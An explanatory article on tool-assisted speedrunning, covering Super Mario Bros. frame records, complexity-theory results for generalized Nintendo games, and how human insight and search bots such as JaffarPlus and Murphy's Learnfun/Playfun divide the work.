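Tool-assisted records can also look close to the minimum time. In July 2005, pom submitted a run of *Super Mario Bros.* whose last input came on frame 17,974. The player's previous file had ended on frame 17,978, and an unpublished one by Phil on frame 17,979. Since all three ended within five frames of each other, anyone extending the trend would have expected a few more improvements of about that size.

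By the end of 2010, the record was 17,868 frames. HappyLee had saved the last frame, so klmz's run must have taken 17,869, or 105 fewer than pom's. HappyLee's submission credits klmz with a way to grab the flagpole without the flag coming down. This glitch usually saves one 21-frame step per level, which would total 105 frames over the five levels on the route that end at a flagpole (1-1, 4-1, 8-1, 8-2 and 8-3).

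The agreement could be partly luck. The submissions don't break the total down by level, and other tricks or small differences between emulators may have contributed. But the glitch very probably explains most of the drop, since at four or five frames per record, the same gain would have taken more than 20 further improvements.

The controller-reading trick in *Super Mario Bros. 3* made a much bigger difference, cutting one category from almost three minutes to less than a second. Nobody could have predicted this drop by fitting a curve to the earlier times, because its size depended on how the game reads the controller, not on how well people had been playing.

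A statistical model can treat occasional large drops in the record time as part of the normal variation, and could then estimate how often they happen across many games. To know whether a particular game has one left, somebody still has to find the glitch or prove that it doesn't exist.

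## What complexity theory says about input search

Search programs can try only a tiny fraction of the possible input sequences. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, partly answers whether a cleverer algorithm could find the fastest run directly.

Complexity theory mostly deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about any instance of a certain kind, such as "Can Mario get from the start of this level to the flagpole?" An algorithm solves this problem if it answers correctly for every level. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the level's size $n$, such as $n^3$. Computer scientists count this as fast because an exponential number of steps, such as $2^n$, eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$.

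A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An input file is such a proof if it isn't vastly longer than the level's description, since the computer only has to replay it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete.

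PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

These terms describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, so they don't apply to a game with 32 fixed levels. The theorems are about generalized games, which keep the original physics, enemies and blocks but allow levels of any size.

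### How a formula becomes a Mario level

Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2012), in *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard*, proved that reaching the flagpole in generalized *Super Mario Bros.* is NP-hard. They did this by translating 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into Mario levels. In 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A small example is

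$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Each bracket is called a clause and needs at least one true entry. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices.

The level consists of gadgets, small arrangements of blocks and enemies that allow only certain movements:

- In a variable gadget, Mario drops down one of two passages, which stand for "true" and "false". He can't jump back up to change his mind.
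- The passage then leads him past every clause gadget that contains his choice. There he hits a block from below, and a Star pops out into a chamber above and bounces around until he collects it.
- After the last variable, a final path takes Mario through all the chambers. Rotating bars of fire block each one, and he can pass unharmed only if a Star is waiting there to make him invincible.

Suppose Mario chooses true for $x$, false for $y$ and true for $z$.

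| Choice | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is true | Star | | |
| $y$ is false | | Star | |
| $z$ is true | Star | Star | |

The third chamber has no Star, so he can't finish. If he makes $y$ true instead, he releases Stars for clauses 1 and 3 and can reach the flagpole.

The passages have to cross, so the level also needs a crossover gadget that keeps Mario from switching between them. Mario starts the level with a mushroom that makes him big. On the horizontal route, an enemy shrinks him, he walks through a gap one tile high, and another mushroom on the far side makes him big again. While he is small, he can't break the bricks above him, so he can't leave upward. On the vertical route he stays big, so he can break the bricks but can't fit through the gaps at the sides. Breaking the bricks also opens a way out of the horizontal route, but this doesn't matter because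 the level always sends Mario along the horizontal route first.

A computer can quickly translate any 3-SAT formula into a Mario level that can be finished if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast algorithm for deciding whether any given level can be finished would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP. The proof shows that some levels are hard, but the levels Nintendo designed may be much easier.

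### Results for other games

Aloupis and colleagues applied similar constructions to four other series.

| Generalized games | Result | Main elements in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* 1–3, *The Lost Levels*, *Super Mario World* | NP-hard | Stars, bricks and enemies |
| *Donkey Kong Country* 1–3 | PSPACE-complete | a tire, a balloon or a moving barrel that works as a door |
| *The Legend of Zelda* | NP-hard | pushable blocks |
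| *Zelda II* | NP-hard | keys and locked doors |
| *A Link to the Past* | PSPACE-complete | gates and floor switches |
| *Ocarina of Time* and four other *Zelda* games | PSPACE-complete | sliding ice blocks |
| All *Metroid* games | NP-hard | enemies that crawl around platforms |
| All *Pokémon* role-playing games | NP-hard | Trainers who walk up to the player and start a fight |

If Trainers are the only obstacles in *Pokémon*, the problem is NP-complete. Each Trainer fights at most once, so a solution is always short enough to check in polynomial time.

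Two games from earlier sections also have complexity results. According to *How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine* (2025), Michal Forišek proved that *Prince of Persia* is PSPACE-complete. In *TrackMania is NP-complete*, Dernoncourt (2014) proved by reduction from 3-SAT that deciding whether an untimed track of unlimited size can be finished is NP-complete.

Researchers are still classifying games by complexity. Tirmazi, Tirmazi and Tran (2024), in *Computational Complexity of Game Boy Games*, proved four more NP-hard, including *Donkey Kong* and *Harvest Moon GB*. *Puzznic is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) covers a tile-matching puzzle. *Push-1 is PSPACE-complete, and the automated verification of motion planning gadgets* (2025) and *Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* (2025) deal with a puzzle in which the player pushes one block at a time. Aloupis and colleagues had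 found that blocks in *Pokémon* follow the same rules, so generalized *Pokémon* should also be PSPACE-hard. The argument doesn't extend to the first *Zelda*, where each block moves only once.

### Doors and very long solutions

A clause gadget in the Mario proof changes only once, when the Star appears, but Demaine, Viglietta and Williams (2016), in *Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought*, built a door that Mario can open and close repeatedly. The door uses a Spiny, an enemy that kills small Mario if he jumps on it. The Spiny walks back and forth on one side of a rotating bar of fire that Mario can't pass. While the Spiny is on the right, the door is open and Mario can use a passage on the left. To use the passage on the right, he first has to hit a brick from below, which bounces the Spiny to the left and closes the door. He can reopen the door by bouncing the Spiny back from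 another path.

With doors, a level can represent formulas of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$ there is a $z$ that makes all the clauses true." The level makes Mario pass the clauses with $y$ true, then sends him back to repeat them with $y$ false. He may choose a new $z$ the second time, but he has to keep the same $x$. A formula with $k$ "for every" variables requires $2^k$ passes. With 100 such variables, Mario would need about $10^{30}$ passes, so even replaying a correct input file would take far too long.

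A search for such a solution can still use very little memory. To find out whether Mario can get from state $s$ to state $t$ in $2^k$ frames, a program can try every possible state $m$ as the halfway point:

$$R_k(s,t) \text{ is true if } R_{k-1}(s,m) \text{ and } R_{k-1}(m,t) \text{ are true for some } m.$$

It handles each half the same way and stores only one halfway state per level of halving. If the NES's 2,048 bytes of working memory were its complete state, a search over 32,768 frames would need 15 halfway states, or 30 kilobytes. But the search could take around $10^{74{,}000}$ steps, more than trying every input sequence for the 27,926-frame run discussed earlier.

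### When the game forgets what is off screen

Both hardness proofs for *Super Mario Bros.* require the game to keep track of a Star or a Spiny that is far away. The real game stops tracking enemies soon after they leave the screen, and reloads them in their original positions if they come back into view. It also allows at most six moving objects on screen, including Mario.

Under these limits, Demaine and colleagues proved that a program can solve any level in polynomial time. A game state consists of the screen's position in the level, a few objects, the random number and a small amount of other data. Doubling a level's length about doubles the number of states, and a breadth-first search through all of them finds the fastest way to the flagpole. The result extends to whole games, in which Mario may have to lose lives on purpose to enter the next section with a suitable random number.

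In practice, the number of states is still far too large. Positions in the proof are multiples of a sixteenth of a pixel on a screen 256 pixels wide and high, so each object can be in $4{,}096^2$ places. Six objects and 32,767 random numbers give up to $10^{48}$ combinations for every position of the screen, before counting speeds. Many of these never occur, but the estimate shows why a polynomial-time algorithm can be useless on a real computer.

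The difficulty also depends on how the game stores its levels. *Super Mario Bros.* can store a row of up to 16 identical blocks as a single entry. If an entry could describe a row of any length, a short file could describe an exponentially long level, and finishing the game would be NP-hard again. Demaine and colleagues proved this with the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Mario can either spend time collecting each row of coins or skip it through a pipe, and he has to earn enough extra lives before the timer runs out. This problem is only weakly NP-hard, meaning that its difficulty depends on very large numbers.

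### Computers made of Goombas

Some later Mario games are undecidable if the number of enemies has no limit. The proof uses counter machines, simple computers whose memory is a few whole numbers called counters. A counter machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. Two counters of unlimited size are enough for any computation, so no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

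*You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) builds counter machines in the *New Super Mario Bros.* series and both *Super Mario Maker* games. In most of its levels, the number of Goombas in one place represents the value of a counter. One path adds a Goomba, another removes one, and Mario can use a third only when none are left. He can reach the exit if and only if the machine stops. A program that tries every input sequence in order of length will eventually solve any solvable level, but it may run forever on an unsolvable one, and no general method can determine in advance whether a level is solvable.

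The real games have a timer and limit the number of enemies. In *New Super Mario Bros. Wii*, the researchers fitted a complete programmable machine with eight counters on one screen, but a pipe there releases a new Goomba only if fewer than eight are on screen. Up to eight Goombas can be divided among the eight counters in only 12,870 ways, which a program could easily list.

In 2016 Demaine told MIT News that PSPACE was the "final home" of the original *Super Mario Bros.* Ani, Demaine and colleagues have since qualified this in *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* (2024), because an enemy called Lakitu can throw any number of Spinies. The game is known to be in PSPACE only if the number of enemies is limited, and it is still unknown whether it is undecidable without such limits. Their paper brings the number of 2D Mario games known to be PSPACE-hard to 14 out of 16. For the other two, *Super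 Mario Land* and *Super Mario Run*, they couldn't build a door and proved only NP-hardness.

### The complexity of saving time

Speedrunners already know that their games can be finished, so *The complexity of speedrunning video games* (Lafond, 2018) starts from a complete run and examines how much time a player can save. It models a level as a list of opportunities to save time, each of which requires the player to give something up.

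One such opportunity is damage boosting, or getting hit on purpose. In the first stage of *Castlevania*, the hero can jump into a bat, which knocks him over a wall and saves 30 to 40 seconds. Since he has limited health, choosing which hits to take is a knapsack problem. Suppose he can take 6 points of damage. One hit does 4 points of damage and saves 10 seconds, and two others do 3 points and save 7 seconds each. The first hit saves the most time per point, but the other two together save 14 seconds.

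A program can solve this by going through the opportunities in order. Let $H(i,t)$ be the most health the hero can have left after saving exactly $t$ seconds with some of the first $i$ opportunities. If opportunity $i$ costs $d_i$ health and saves $t_i$ seconds, then

$$H(i,t) = \min\big(h,\ \max\big(H(i-1,t),\ H(i-1,t-t_i)-d_i\big)\big),$$

where $h$ is full health and any choice that kills the hero is excluded. The two terms inside the maximum correspond to skipping the hit and taking it. Health items fit the same formula, with a negative $d_i$ and a negative $t_i$ for the detour. By rounding the time savings, a program can get within any chosen percentage of the best total in polynomial time.

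The problem becomes harder if the player can lose a life to restore full health. Lafond proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even half of the best possible time saving. In the proof, the hero starts with $s + 1$ health and two lives. At a checkpoint he can take 1 point of damage, which is useful only if it kills him and so restores his health. The earlier hits must therefore add up to exactly $s$, and deciding whether such a set of hits exists is NP-complete. If one exists, the player can save $2s - 1$ seconds, and otherwise at most $s - 1$. An algorithm that always achieved half of the best saving would save at least $s - \tfrac{1}{2}$ seconds in the first case, so we could tell from its result whether the set exists.

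This difficulty also arises only when the numbers involved are huge. Lafond gives an exact algorithm whose number of steps grows as $n^2 h^2 \ell$ for $n$ opportunities, $h$ health and $\ell$ lives. With 1,000 opportunities, 16 health and 3 lives, that is about 770 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Lafond also studies the order of stages in games such as *Mega Man*, where each boss leaves a weapon that works especially well against certain others. A fast algorithm finds the best order if the player can save time at only one point in each stage, such as the boss fight, but the problem is NP-hard with several such points per stage. Taking any order and its reverse and keeping the better one achieves at least half of the best possible saving, because the best weapon for each fight is available in time in one of the two orders. With only eight stages, a program can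 try all 40,320 orders.

Lafond's model leaves out some difficulties that TAS authors face. It adds up fixed time savings, although frame rules and random numbers can cancel them. The list of opportunities to save time may also be incomplete. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) makes this point about *Ocarina of Time*, in which players keep finding useful glitches, so no route is likely to be final.

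### What follows for a real cartridge

The NES's 2,048 bytes of working memory hold 16,384 bits, so they have $2^{16{,}384}$ possible states, or about $10^{4{,}932}$. The processor, the picture chip and some cartridges add more states, but the total is still finite. A fastest run never visits the same state twice, because cutting the inputs between the two visits would make it shorter. In principle, a complete breadth-first search would therefore find the minimum time of any NES game.

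The hardness theorems set no lower limit on the work needed for one particular game. Formally, finding the minimum time for *Super Mario Bros.* is an easy problem because a program that prints the correct number solves it in one step, but nobody has proved which number is correct.

Exhaustive search won't settle this. eien86's computer examined 2.1 million states a second for *Metroid*, and at that rate, going through $10^{4{,}932}$ states would take about $10^{4{,}918}$ years. Most of those states never occur in play, but a search over the 17,868 frames of HappyLee's run would produce about $10^{1{,}350}$ states even at a branching factor of 1.19, the median for the Atari games.

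Practical searches succeed because commercial levels are very different from the ones in the proofs. In a 3-SAT level with 200 clauses, HappyLee's random jumper would get through every variable gadget easily because both passages lead onward, so savestates there wouldn't help. A wrong choice would stop it only at the bars of fire. A random set of choices satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it would satisfy all 200 about 2.5 times in a trillion (treating the clauses as independent).

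In an ordinary level, a bad jump usually kills Mario within seconds. The game stores little of what he did on earlier screens, so his past actions affect later play mainly through his position, his speed, the timers and the random numbers. A program can therefore search one short section at a time and reject failures early. This was harder in *Metroid*, where the random numbers and lag linked each room to the next.

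### Glitches that break the gadgets

Aloupis and colleagues assumed that the games work as their developers intended, and excluded major glitches such as one that lets players finish *Super Mario World* in under three minutes. Demaine and colleagues point out that smaller glitches also break the proof for *Super Mario Bros.* Mario can pass through a wall at least two tiles high by jumping between two of its tiles at the right speed and then steering away. Small Mario can also jump through a brick with an enemy on top if he hits it twice quickly enough. By passing through walls, Mario may be able to reach the flagpole even when the formula has no solution.

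The 2016 gadgets therefore contain no walls two tiles high, and a bar of fire on the door's brick kills Mario if he jumps through it. The researchers also tested the gadgets in modified copies of the NES game. Another glitch could still break them, but that alone wouldn't make the game easy to solve, because somebody might repair the gadgets again.

A glitch that skips the levels makes their difficulty irrelevant. The 13-frame run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* gets from the title screen to the ending without playing a level, so the same inputs would presumably still finish the game if a designer replaced every level with an enormous 3-SAT puzzle.

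## What people contribute and what the search contributes

In most of the projects described so far, people found the glitches and chose the route before any program searched for inputs. The table divides the work into six tasks and gives an example of who did each.

| Task | Example | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an oddity | a wall kick in *Super Mario 64* that almost reaches a roof | blazesoul13, a live player |
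| Explaining it | the vanishing bomb in *Super Mario 64* | Buchanan and Kehne |
| Choosing a route | the order of the pellets in a level of *Pac-Man* | Randil, a TAS author |
| Setting the search's goal and limits | extra points for pellets and fruit in *Pac-Man Championship Edition* | eien86 |
| Optimizing frames | the opening minutes of the same run | the search bot JaffarPlus |
| Checking the result | a weak stretch later in the same run | WarHippy, who also rebuilt it |

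### Ideas that came before any search

Players can know about a quirk in a game for years before anyone finds a use for it. One star in *Super Mario 64* normally requires a magic carpet ride of about 1 minute 45 seconds. According to *The Holy Grail of SM64*, an article on speedrun.com, blazesoul13 found in April 2009 that a strange kick off the wall of the house there took Mario almost to the roof. Other players skipped the ride with different tricks, but most were far too hard for live runs. In September 2023 the TAS author Krithalith turned the old kick into a working method, and two days later released an easier version that uses only simple stick directions and saves live players about 45 seconds.

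Sometimes a player works out why a trick should work before performing it. In a 2014 interview with Kotaku Australia, Scott Buchanan describes a level where the water around a town rises and falls. The game stores the water's height as a 16-bit signed number, so raising it one unit above the maximum of 32,767 turns it into −32,768. Buchanan guessed that very high water would wrap around to the lowest level. He confirmed this by changing the value in memory, and only then raised the water by playing. Whenever Mario leaves the town, the game uses the current water level as the middle of the cycle for his next visit. By always leaving at high water, Buchanan raised the level until it alternated between the two extremes, which let Mario swim to a star without jumping.

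By editing the value first, Buchanan learned that the idea was worth the long work of raising the water. A search bot would have had no hint of this, because raising the water does nothing useful until the height wraps around.

### Half an A press

Buchanan collected that star for the A Button Challenge, the attempt to press A (the jump button) as few times as possible. Ukikipedia's *A Button Challenge* traces parts of the challenge back to 2001. An early, nearly complete count came to about 263 presses. The count was about 212 when Buchanan published his first video on the challenge in August 2013, and 118 four months later. By December 2025 players needed 13 presses to collect all 120 stars on the original Japanese version, and they have since reduced this to 11.

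The work requires several kinds of skill. Buchanan told Rock Paper Shotgun that each member of his group had a unique strength. He described himself as patient and good at inventing strategies, while Tyler Kehne read the code. Another member was building a controller that could play their inputs on a real Nintendo 64. The controller mattered for a route in which Mario climbs a ladder of cloned Goombas, because Buchanan feared that the console would run out of memory and crash, though it didn't.

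The challenge's most famous route collects the star "Watch for Rolling Rocks" with half an A press. Players divide a press into pushing the button, holding it and releasing it. In a half press, the player enters the level already holding A. This counts as a full press if the player collects only that star, but in a longer run the player can often keep holding A from an earlier press that was needed anyway.

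The route depends on parallel universes, the invisible copies of the level that lie 65,536 units apart. Mario builds up the speed to reach them by swimming against an underwater slope for hours. The first version took 14.8 hours. In December 2017, Kotaku Australia reported that Buchanan had reduced this to 5.4 hours after another player, Iwer Sonsch, worked out how to use a steeper slope.

The new starting point meant that Buchanan had to recalculate the path. On each frame, the game moves Mario in four quarter steps and checks for ground after each one. It also multiplies his horizontal movement by a factor $n$, which is 1 on flat ground and smaller on slopes. In the simplest case, where he moves straight along one axis, he finds the same piece of ground again only if each quarter step covers almost exactly a whole number $k$ of universes:

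$$\frac{vn}{4} = 65{,}536k,$$

where $v$ is his speed. Suppose he starts on a slope with $n = 0.5$ and lands on flat ground. (These values are invented.) At a speed of 524,288, the first quarter step covers 65,536 units, or one universe. The other three cover 131,072 units each, or six universes altogether. One speed works on both surfaces because one factor is exactly twice the other.

Buchanan needed this combination of one universe and then six, and was surprised to find that two surfaces in the level matched closely enough. Otherwise, Mario would have completed only one quarter step and the game would have crashed.

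Blindly trying buttons would never have produced this route. According to a calculation on TASVideos, one second of *Super Mario 64* allows about $10^{126}$ button sequences, even without the analog stick. A search bot that rewarded Mario for approaching the star would also fail, because the route has him push against a slope for hours without getting any closer. A programmer could make the bot reward speed instead, but would first have to know why Mario needed it.

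This kind of reasoning also involves some searching. Kehne wrote on TASVideos that the ideas behind parallel universes weren't too hard, but that finding routes was "kinda brute force-ish" and he used a huge spreadsheet for it. He was choosing among surfaces and speeds, and there are far fewer of those than button sequences.

In October 2023, Buchanan collected the star without even the half press, using a glitch that another player, Thadortin, had documented about a week earlier. Further work on the old route would probably not have led to the new one, because the new one starts from a different glitch.

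### The Pac-Man run of 2026

*Pac-Man Championship Edition* gives the player five minutes to score as many points as possible. According to TASVideos' *Pac-Man Championship Edition*, eating all the pellets on one side of the maze makes an item such as a cherry appear, and collecting it brings new pellets. Power pellets let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for more points.

In 2025 eien86 held a competition on TASVideos for the highest-scoring TAS of the game's NES version. He guessed that the maximum was probably between 500,000 and 600,000 points. He kept his own entry, which he made with JaffarPlus, out of the contest and offered a special mention to anyone who beat it. Entries closed on 9 November, and the results he announced on 15 November showed that all four human entries had outscored the JaffarPlus entry.

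| Run | Points |
|---|---|
| JaffarPlus, 2025 | 635,150 |
| GarbiTheGlitcheress | 637,350 |
| DigitalDuck | 645,700 |
| WarHippy | 737,600 |
| Twisted_Eye | 741,750 |
| JaffarPlus, March 2026 | more than 750,000 |
| The JaffarPlus run after WarHippy's changes | 772,900 |

The top two players used different strategies. WarHippy earned the most points from ghosts, 467,600. Twisted_Eye earned the most from pellets and the most from fruit, for a combined 375,350. WarHippy was 60,000 points ahead with 50 seconds left but still lost.

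eien86, WarHippy and Twisted_Eye (2026), in *NES Pac-Man Championship Edition "maximum score, Normal" in 05:10.472*, explain what had gone wrong with the bot. eien86 had set it to pursue points greedily, so it chased ghosts and neglected pellets. But eating pellets early speeds up the game, leads to more valuable fruit and produces more power pellets. The player falls behind at first and earns much more later.

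The bot had to start discarding states long before this benefit appeared in the score. Even at a branching factor of 1.19, the median for the Atari games, a search that kept every state would exceed 142 million states per frame in under two seconds of game time.

Suppose one state has 10,000 points and 100 eaten pellets, and another has 9,000 points and 150 pellets. (These numbers are also invented.) If the bot ranks states by points, it prefers the first. Now let the scoring function be

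$$r = \text{points} + 30 \times \text{pellets}.$$

The first state gets 13,000 and the second 13,500, so the search is more likely to keep the second long enough to benefit from its pellets. The weight has to be about right. At 10 per pellet the first state would still rank higher, and at 1,000 ghosts would hardly affect the bot's choices.

eien86 made a change of this kind, giving extra value to both pellets and fruit, though he doesn't state the weights. He then ran the search for 29 days, 23 hours and 38 minutes on a processor with 192 cores and 1,536 GB of memory. It made about 3.5 million trials a second and stored 142 million states, which took up 1.2 terabytes. He estimates that it used 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, at a cost of $200.

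In his submission, he lists 9,007,912,619,000 rerecords and calls this 9 quadrillion. Another member pointed out on TASVideos that it is 9 trillion. The rate and duration confirm the smaller figure, since 3.5 million trials a second for 2.59 million seconds makes 9.07 trillion. At that rate, 9 quadrillion would have taken more than 80 years. The file is 18,659 frames long, so the bot made about 480 million trials per frame, or three to four for each stored state. This suggests that its memory was full for most of the run and that the scoring function determined which states were kept on nearly every frame.

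eien86 submitted the result on 7 March 2026, and the judge, nymx, accepted it. WarHippy then noticed that the bot played poorly from about 3:17 onward and rebuilt the rest of the run by hand, which raised the score to about 770,000. Further changes, based partly on Twisted_Eye's strategies, brought it to 772,900. TASVideos published this version around 12 April.

The 2025 bot followed eien86's scoring function, which favored the highest score on every frame. He wanted the highest score after five minutes, which calls for different play. The poor result showed that something was wrong, but eien86 had to find the cause himself, using the human entries as a comparison. It is unclear how much the new scoring function helped, because he also ran a much larger search than before. More computing power alone would probably not have been enough, though, since four people had beaten the old bot without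 it.

eien86 doesn't know why the new search went wrong at 3:17. Perhaps fixed rewards for pellets and fruit suit some parts of the game better than others, but nobody has reported testing this. nymx wrote that the original run used a strategy that "only a BOT can deliver", because people who tried to imitate it would get lost. That may be true of the exact movements, but Twisted_Eye had already put pellets first, and WarHippy improved the bot's version by hand.

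People also caught mistakes in a second run, for the game's three-minute Extra mode. As eien86 recounts on TASVideos, the bot's log showed 392,450 points, but the file he submitted scored only about 378,000 because he had made an error converting the bot's solution into an input file. He discovered this after Spikestuff gained 100 points by changing the ending and Twisted_Eye reported breaking 400,000 by hand. A new search reached 417,200, and WarHippy and Twisted_Eye helped raise that to 445,050. TASVideos (2026) published the run on 13 April.

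### How much of the route a person supplies

A scoring function can contain almost the whole route. For one level of the original *Pac-Man*, eien86 had submitted a run of 44.18 seconds with mscroggs before learning that Randil had already made a much faster one. He then copied Randil's order of pellets into JaffarPlus. The formula that he gives on TASVideos is

$$r = 1000 \times \text{pellets eaten in order} + \text{distance to the next pellet}.$$

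As written, this rewards Pac-Man for staying away from the next pellet, so the program presumably treats the distance as a penalty. Eating pellets out of the planned order earns nothing, so the scoring didn't reward the bot for finding a better order. The bot searched for the fastest way to follow Randil's order.

A person can also leave the route open but limit when the inputs may change. In TASVideos' *The Technical Aspects of Game Causal Connections*, players discussed searching single rooms of the first *Zelda* game. Bisqwit asked whether they could assume that the hero, Link, turns or places bombs only on every sixteenth frame. In an eight-second room, that would leave 30 decisions instead of 480. With five choices per decision, the number of sequences would fall from about $10^{335}$ to $10^{21}$. Ramzi, who started the thread, asked why the number should be 16 and not 7 or 20. If the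 assumption is wrong, even a complete search of the smaller set will miss the fastest solution.

Search is most useful when people can state the goal exactly but can't calculate how to reach it. In *Super Metroid*, the neck movements of the last boss, Mother Brain, depend on the heroine's vertical movement. The rule is simple but the result is chaotic, and the neck's position during one scene can change the time by about 7 seconds. TAS authors had found a good sequence of movements by trial and error, while the best method for live players was several seconds slower.

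According to NobodyNada on Hacker News, a program that searched the fight's possible states led, with speedrunners' help, to a method for live players that matched the old TAS and a new TAS method that was another 41 frames faster. The speedrunners' help mattered because the fastest inputs may be too hard for a person to perform live.

*Super Mario 64* players also have a search bot, Scattershot. RSw reported on TASVideos that it "absolutely rolled TASers" in one level. The post doesn't give the margin or what users set the bot to search for, so it is weak evidence about how much the bot did unaided.

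### Waiting three minutes and pressing A

All these searches started from something people already knew about the game. In the thread on causal connections, Ramzi considered a possible glitch in which Mario stands still for three minutes, the player presses A, and *Super Mario Bros.* jumps to its ending. Nothing in Mario's normal movement would suggest trying this, so Ramzi had thought that only brute force could find it. But he replied in the same post that anyone who understood the code perfectly would know without a test whether the glitch existed.

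Whether brute force could find such a glitch depends on how many button presses the glitch needs. Three minutes is about 10,800 frames, and the NES controller has 255 combinations with at least one button down. The table assumes the player presses buttons on only one, two or three of those frames, and a program tests 2 million sequences a second.

| Frames with a press | Sequences | Time to try them all |
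|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 million | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 3.8 trillion | 22 days |
| 3 | $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 55,000 years |

A real emulator would be much slower, but a program could still find Ramzi's glitch by making a savestate on every frame of the wait. It could not feasibly find a glitch that needed three precisely timed presses unless somebody had an idea of where to look.

Random search has a similar limit. Bisqwit adapted his *Rockman* bot to *Super Mario Bros.*, and by the time of the discussion it had reached level 3-3. It had found only oddities that a player might also run into by chance, such as accidental wall jumps and, once, a jump through a moving platform. It had never passed through a wall, which Bisqwit attributed to the very unlikely inputs required.

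Ramzi suggested that knowledge of the code could shrink the search. If no value in memory carries over from one level to the next, a program can search the levels separately. With $b$ choices per frame and levels of $n$ and $m$ frames, it then has to try

$$b^n + b^m$$

sequences instead of $b^{n+m}$. Boco divided the *Super Mario Bros.* route into 15 sections and calculated that this reduced the total from about $10^{21{,}674}$ sequences to $10^{2{,}901}$, which is still hopeless. Another member, todd, added that the result would be the fastest run only if the sections really were independent, which somebody could perhaps prove from the code.

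In the later dispute about the upward warp in *Super Mario 64*, Ramzi was less confident in code reading, arguing on TASVideos that it's hard to tell from code which parts of memory it can affect. nim replied that each instruction changes only what it names, and that the game contains no code that could write to an arbitrary address. But earlier in the same thread, Personman had quoted a hacker who took a quick look at the source and found code that writes outside its intended area if the stored sound setting is too large. This doesn't refute nim, because ordinary play may never produce such a setting, but it does show why reading one line at a time isn't enough, since a line that is harmless with the expected values can be dangerous with others.

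Another TASVideos member objected that brute force treats a game as a black box, and recommended symbolic execution, a method that combines the two approaches. A program that uses this technique follows the game's code with unknowns in place of specific button presses. If the code started the ending whenever a timer reached 10,800 and the player was holding A, ordinary search would have to try inputs until some happened to meet both conditions. Symbolic execution would produce the condition itself, and a solver could then look for inputs that satisfy it. But each decision in the code that depends on an unknown can split the calculation in two, so 40 in a row could produce a trillion cases.

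Code reading and search can also fail because they leave out part of the machine. The rising platforms in the Wii version of *Super Mario 64* are the nearest real equivalent of Ramzi's glitch. According to Game8's *Mario 64 Completed Without Pressing the A Button*, players discovered in 2018 that the platforms drift upward. Marbler waited three days, or nearly 8 million frames, for them to rise. The drift comes from the Wii's emulator, so reading the game's source code wouldn't have revealed it, and a search on an accurate Nintendo 64 emulator could have run forever without finding it.

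## Search from saved states in machine-learning research

eien86 had to work out for himself how many points a pellet should be worth to his *Pac-Man Championship Edition* bot. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, tried to derive a scoring function automatically from a short recording of a person playing. His program Learnfun produces the scoring function, and a second program, Playfun, uses it to play NES games with savestates. The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the programs are real.

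Murphy used the TAS emulator FCEUX, and other researchers also used speedrunners' tools. In *Automated Game Design Learning* (2017), Osborn, Summerville and Mateas chose the NES partly because its emulators give fine control over a game and its players share a library of recorded runs.

### Finding values that go up

Learnfun reads only the NES's 2,048 bytes of memory, not the picture. Its premise is that certain values, such as the score or Mario's position, rise when a player is doing well. A single byte is often not enough to show progress. For example, the level number falls from 4 to 1 when Mario enters a new world. Learnfun therefore searches for lists of bytes that it can compare in order, the way words are alphabetized letter by letter.

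Suppose a recording contains these four moments.

| Moment | World | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The world number never falls, so it can come first in the list. The level number falls between moments 3 and 4, but the world number rises there, so the level can come second. The position matters only between moments 1 and 2, where the world and level numbers stay the same and the position rises. Compared in this order, every moment ranks above the one before it.

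Learnfun builds each list by adding suitable bytes at random until no more fit. It makes dozens of lists from different parts of the recording, because a list that fits the whole recording may miss short-term progress. For example, Mario sometimes has to step back to get around an obstacle. Each list's weight is its rank at the end of the recording minus its rank at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. A list that climbs steadily gets a weight near 1, and one that ends where it began gets a weight of 0.

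Murphy at first calculated these weights wrongly, giving credit to lists that merely started high. He noticed the error while writing the paper, after he had spent a long time adjusting the search. Correcting it improved the play more than the adjustments had.

### Trying out futures

The first version of the search tried all 256 button combinations on each frame and kept the best one. Mario twitched on the spot, because a single frame of input rarely affects his progress on the next frame. Murphy therefore cut the human recording into pieces of ten frames and built longer sequences from those. Playfun keeps 40 such sequences, called futures, each between 50 and 800 frames long, and repeats the following steps:

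1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
2. From a savestate, it plays one of these moves and then tries what remains of all 40 futures, reloading between them. It does the same for the other moves.
3. It commits to the move that led to the best results, counting only the futures in which the weighted lists went up. Bad futures don't count against a move, because the program doesn't have to follow them.
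4. It replaces the worst futures with new random ones or altered copies of the best, and extends the rest.

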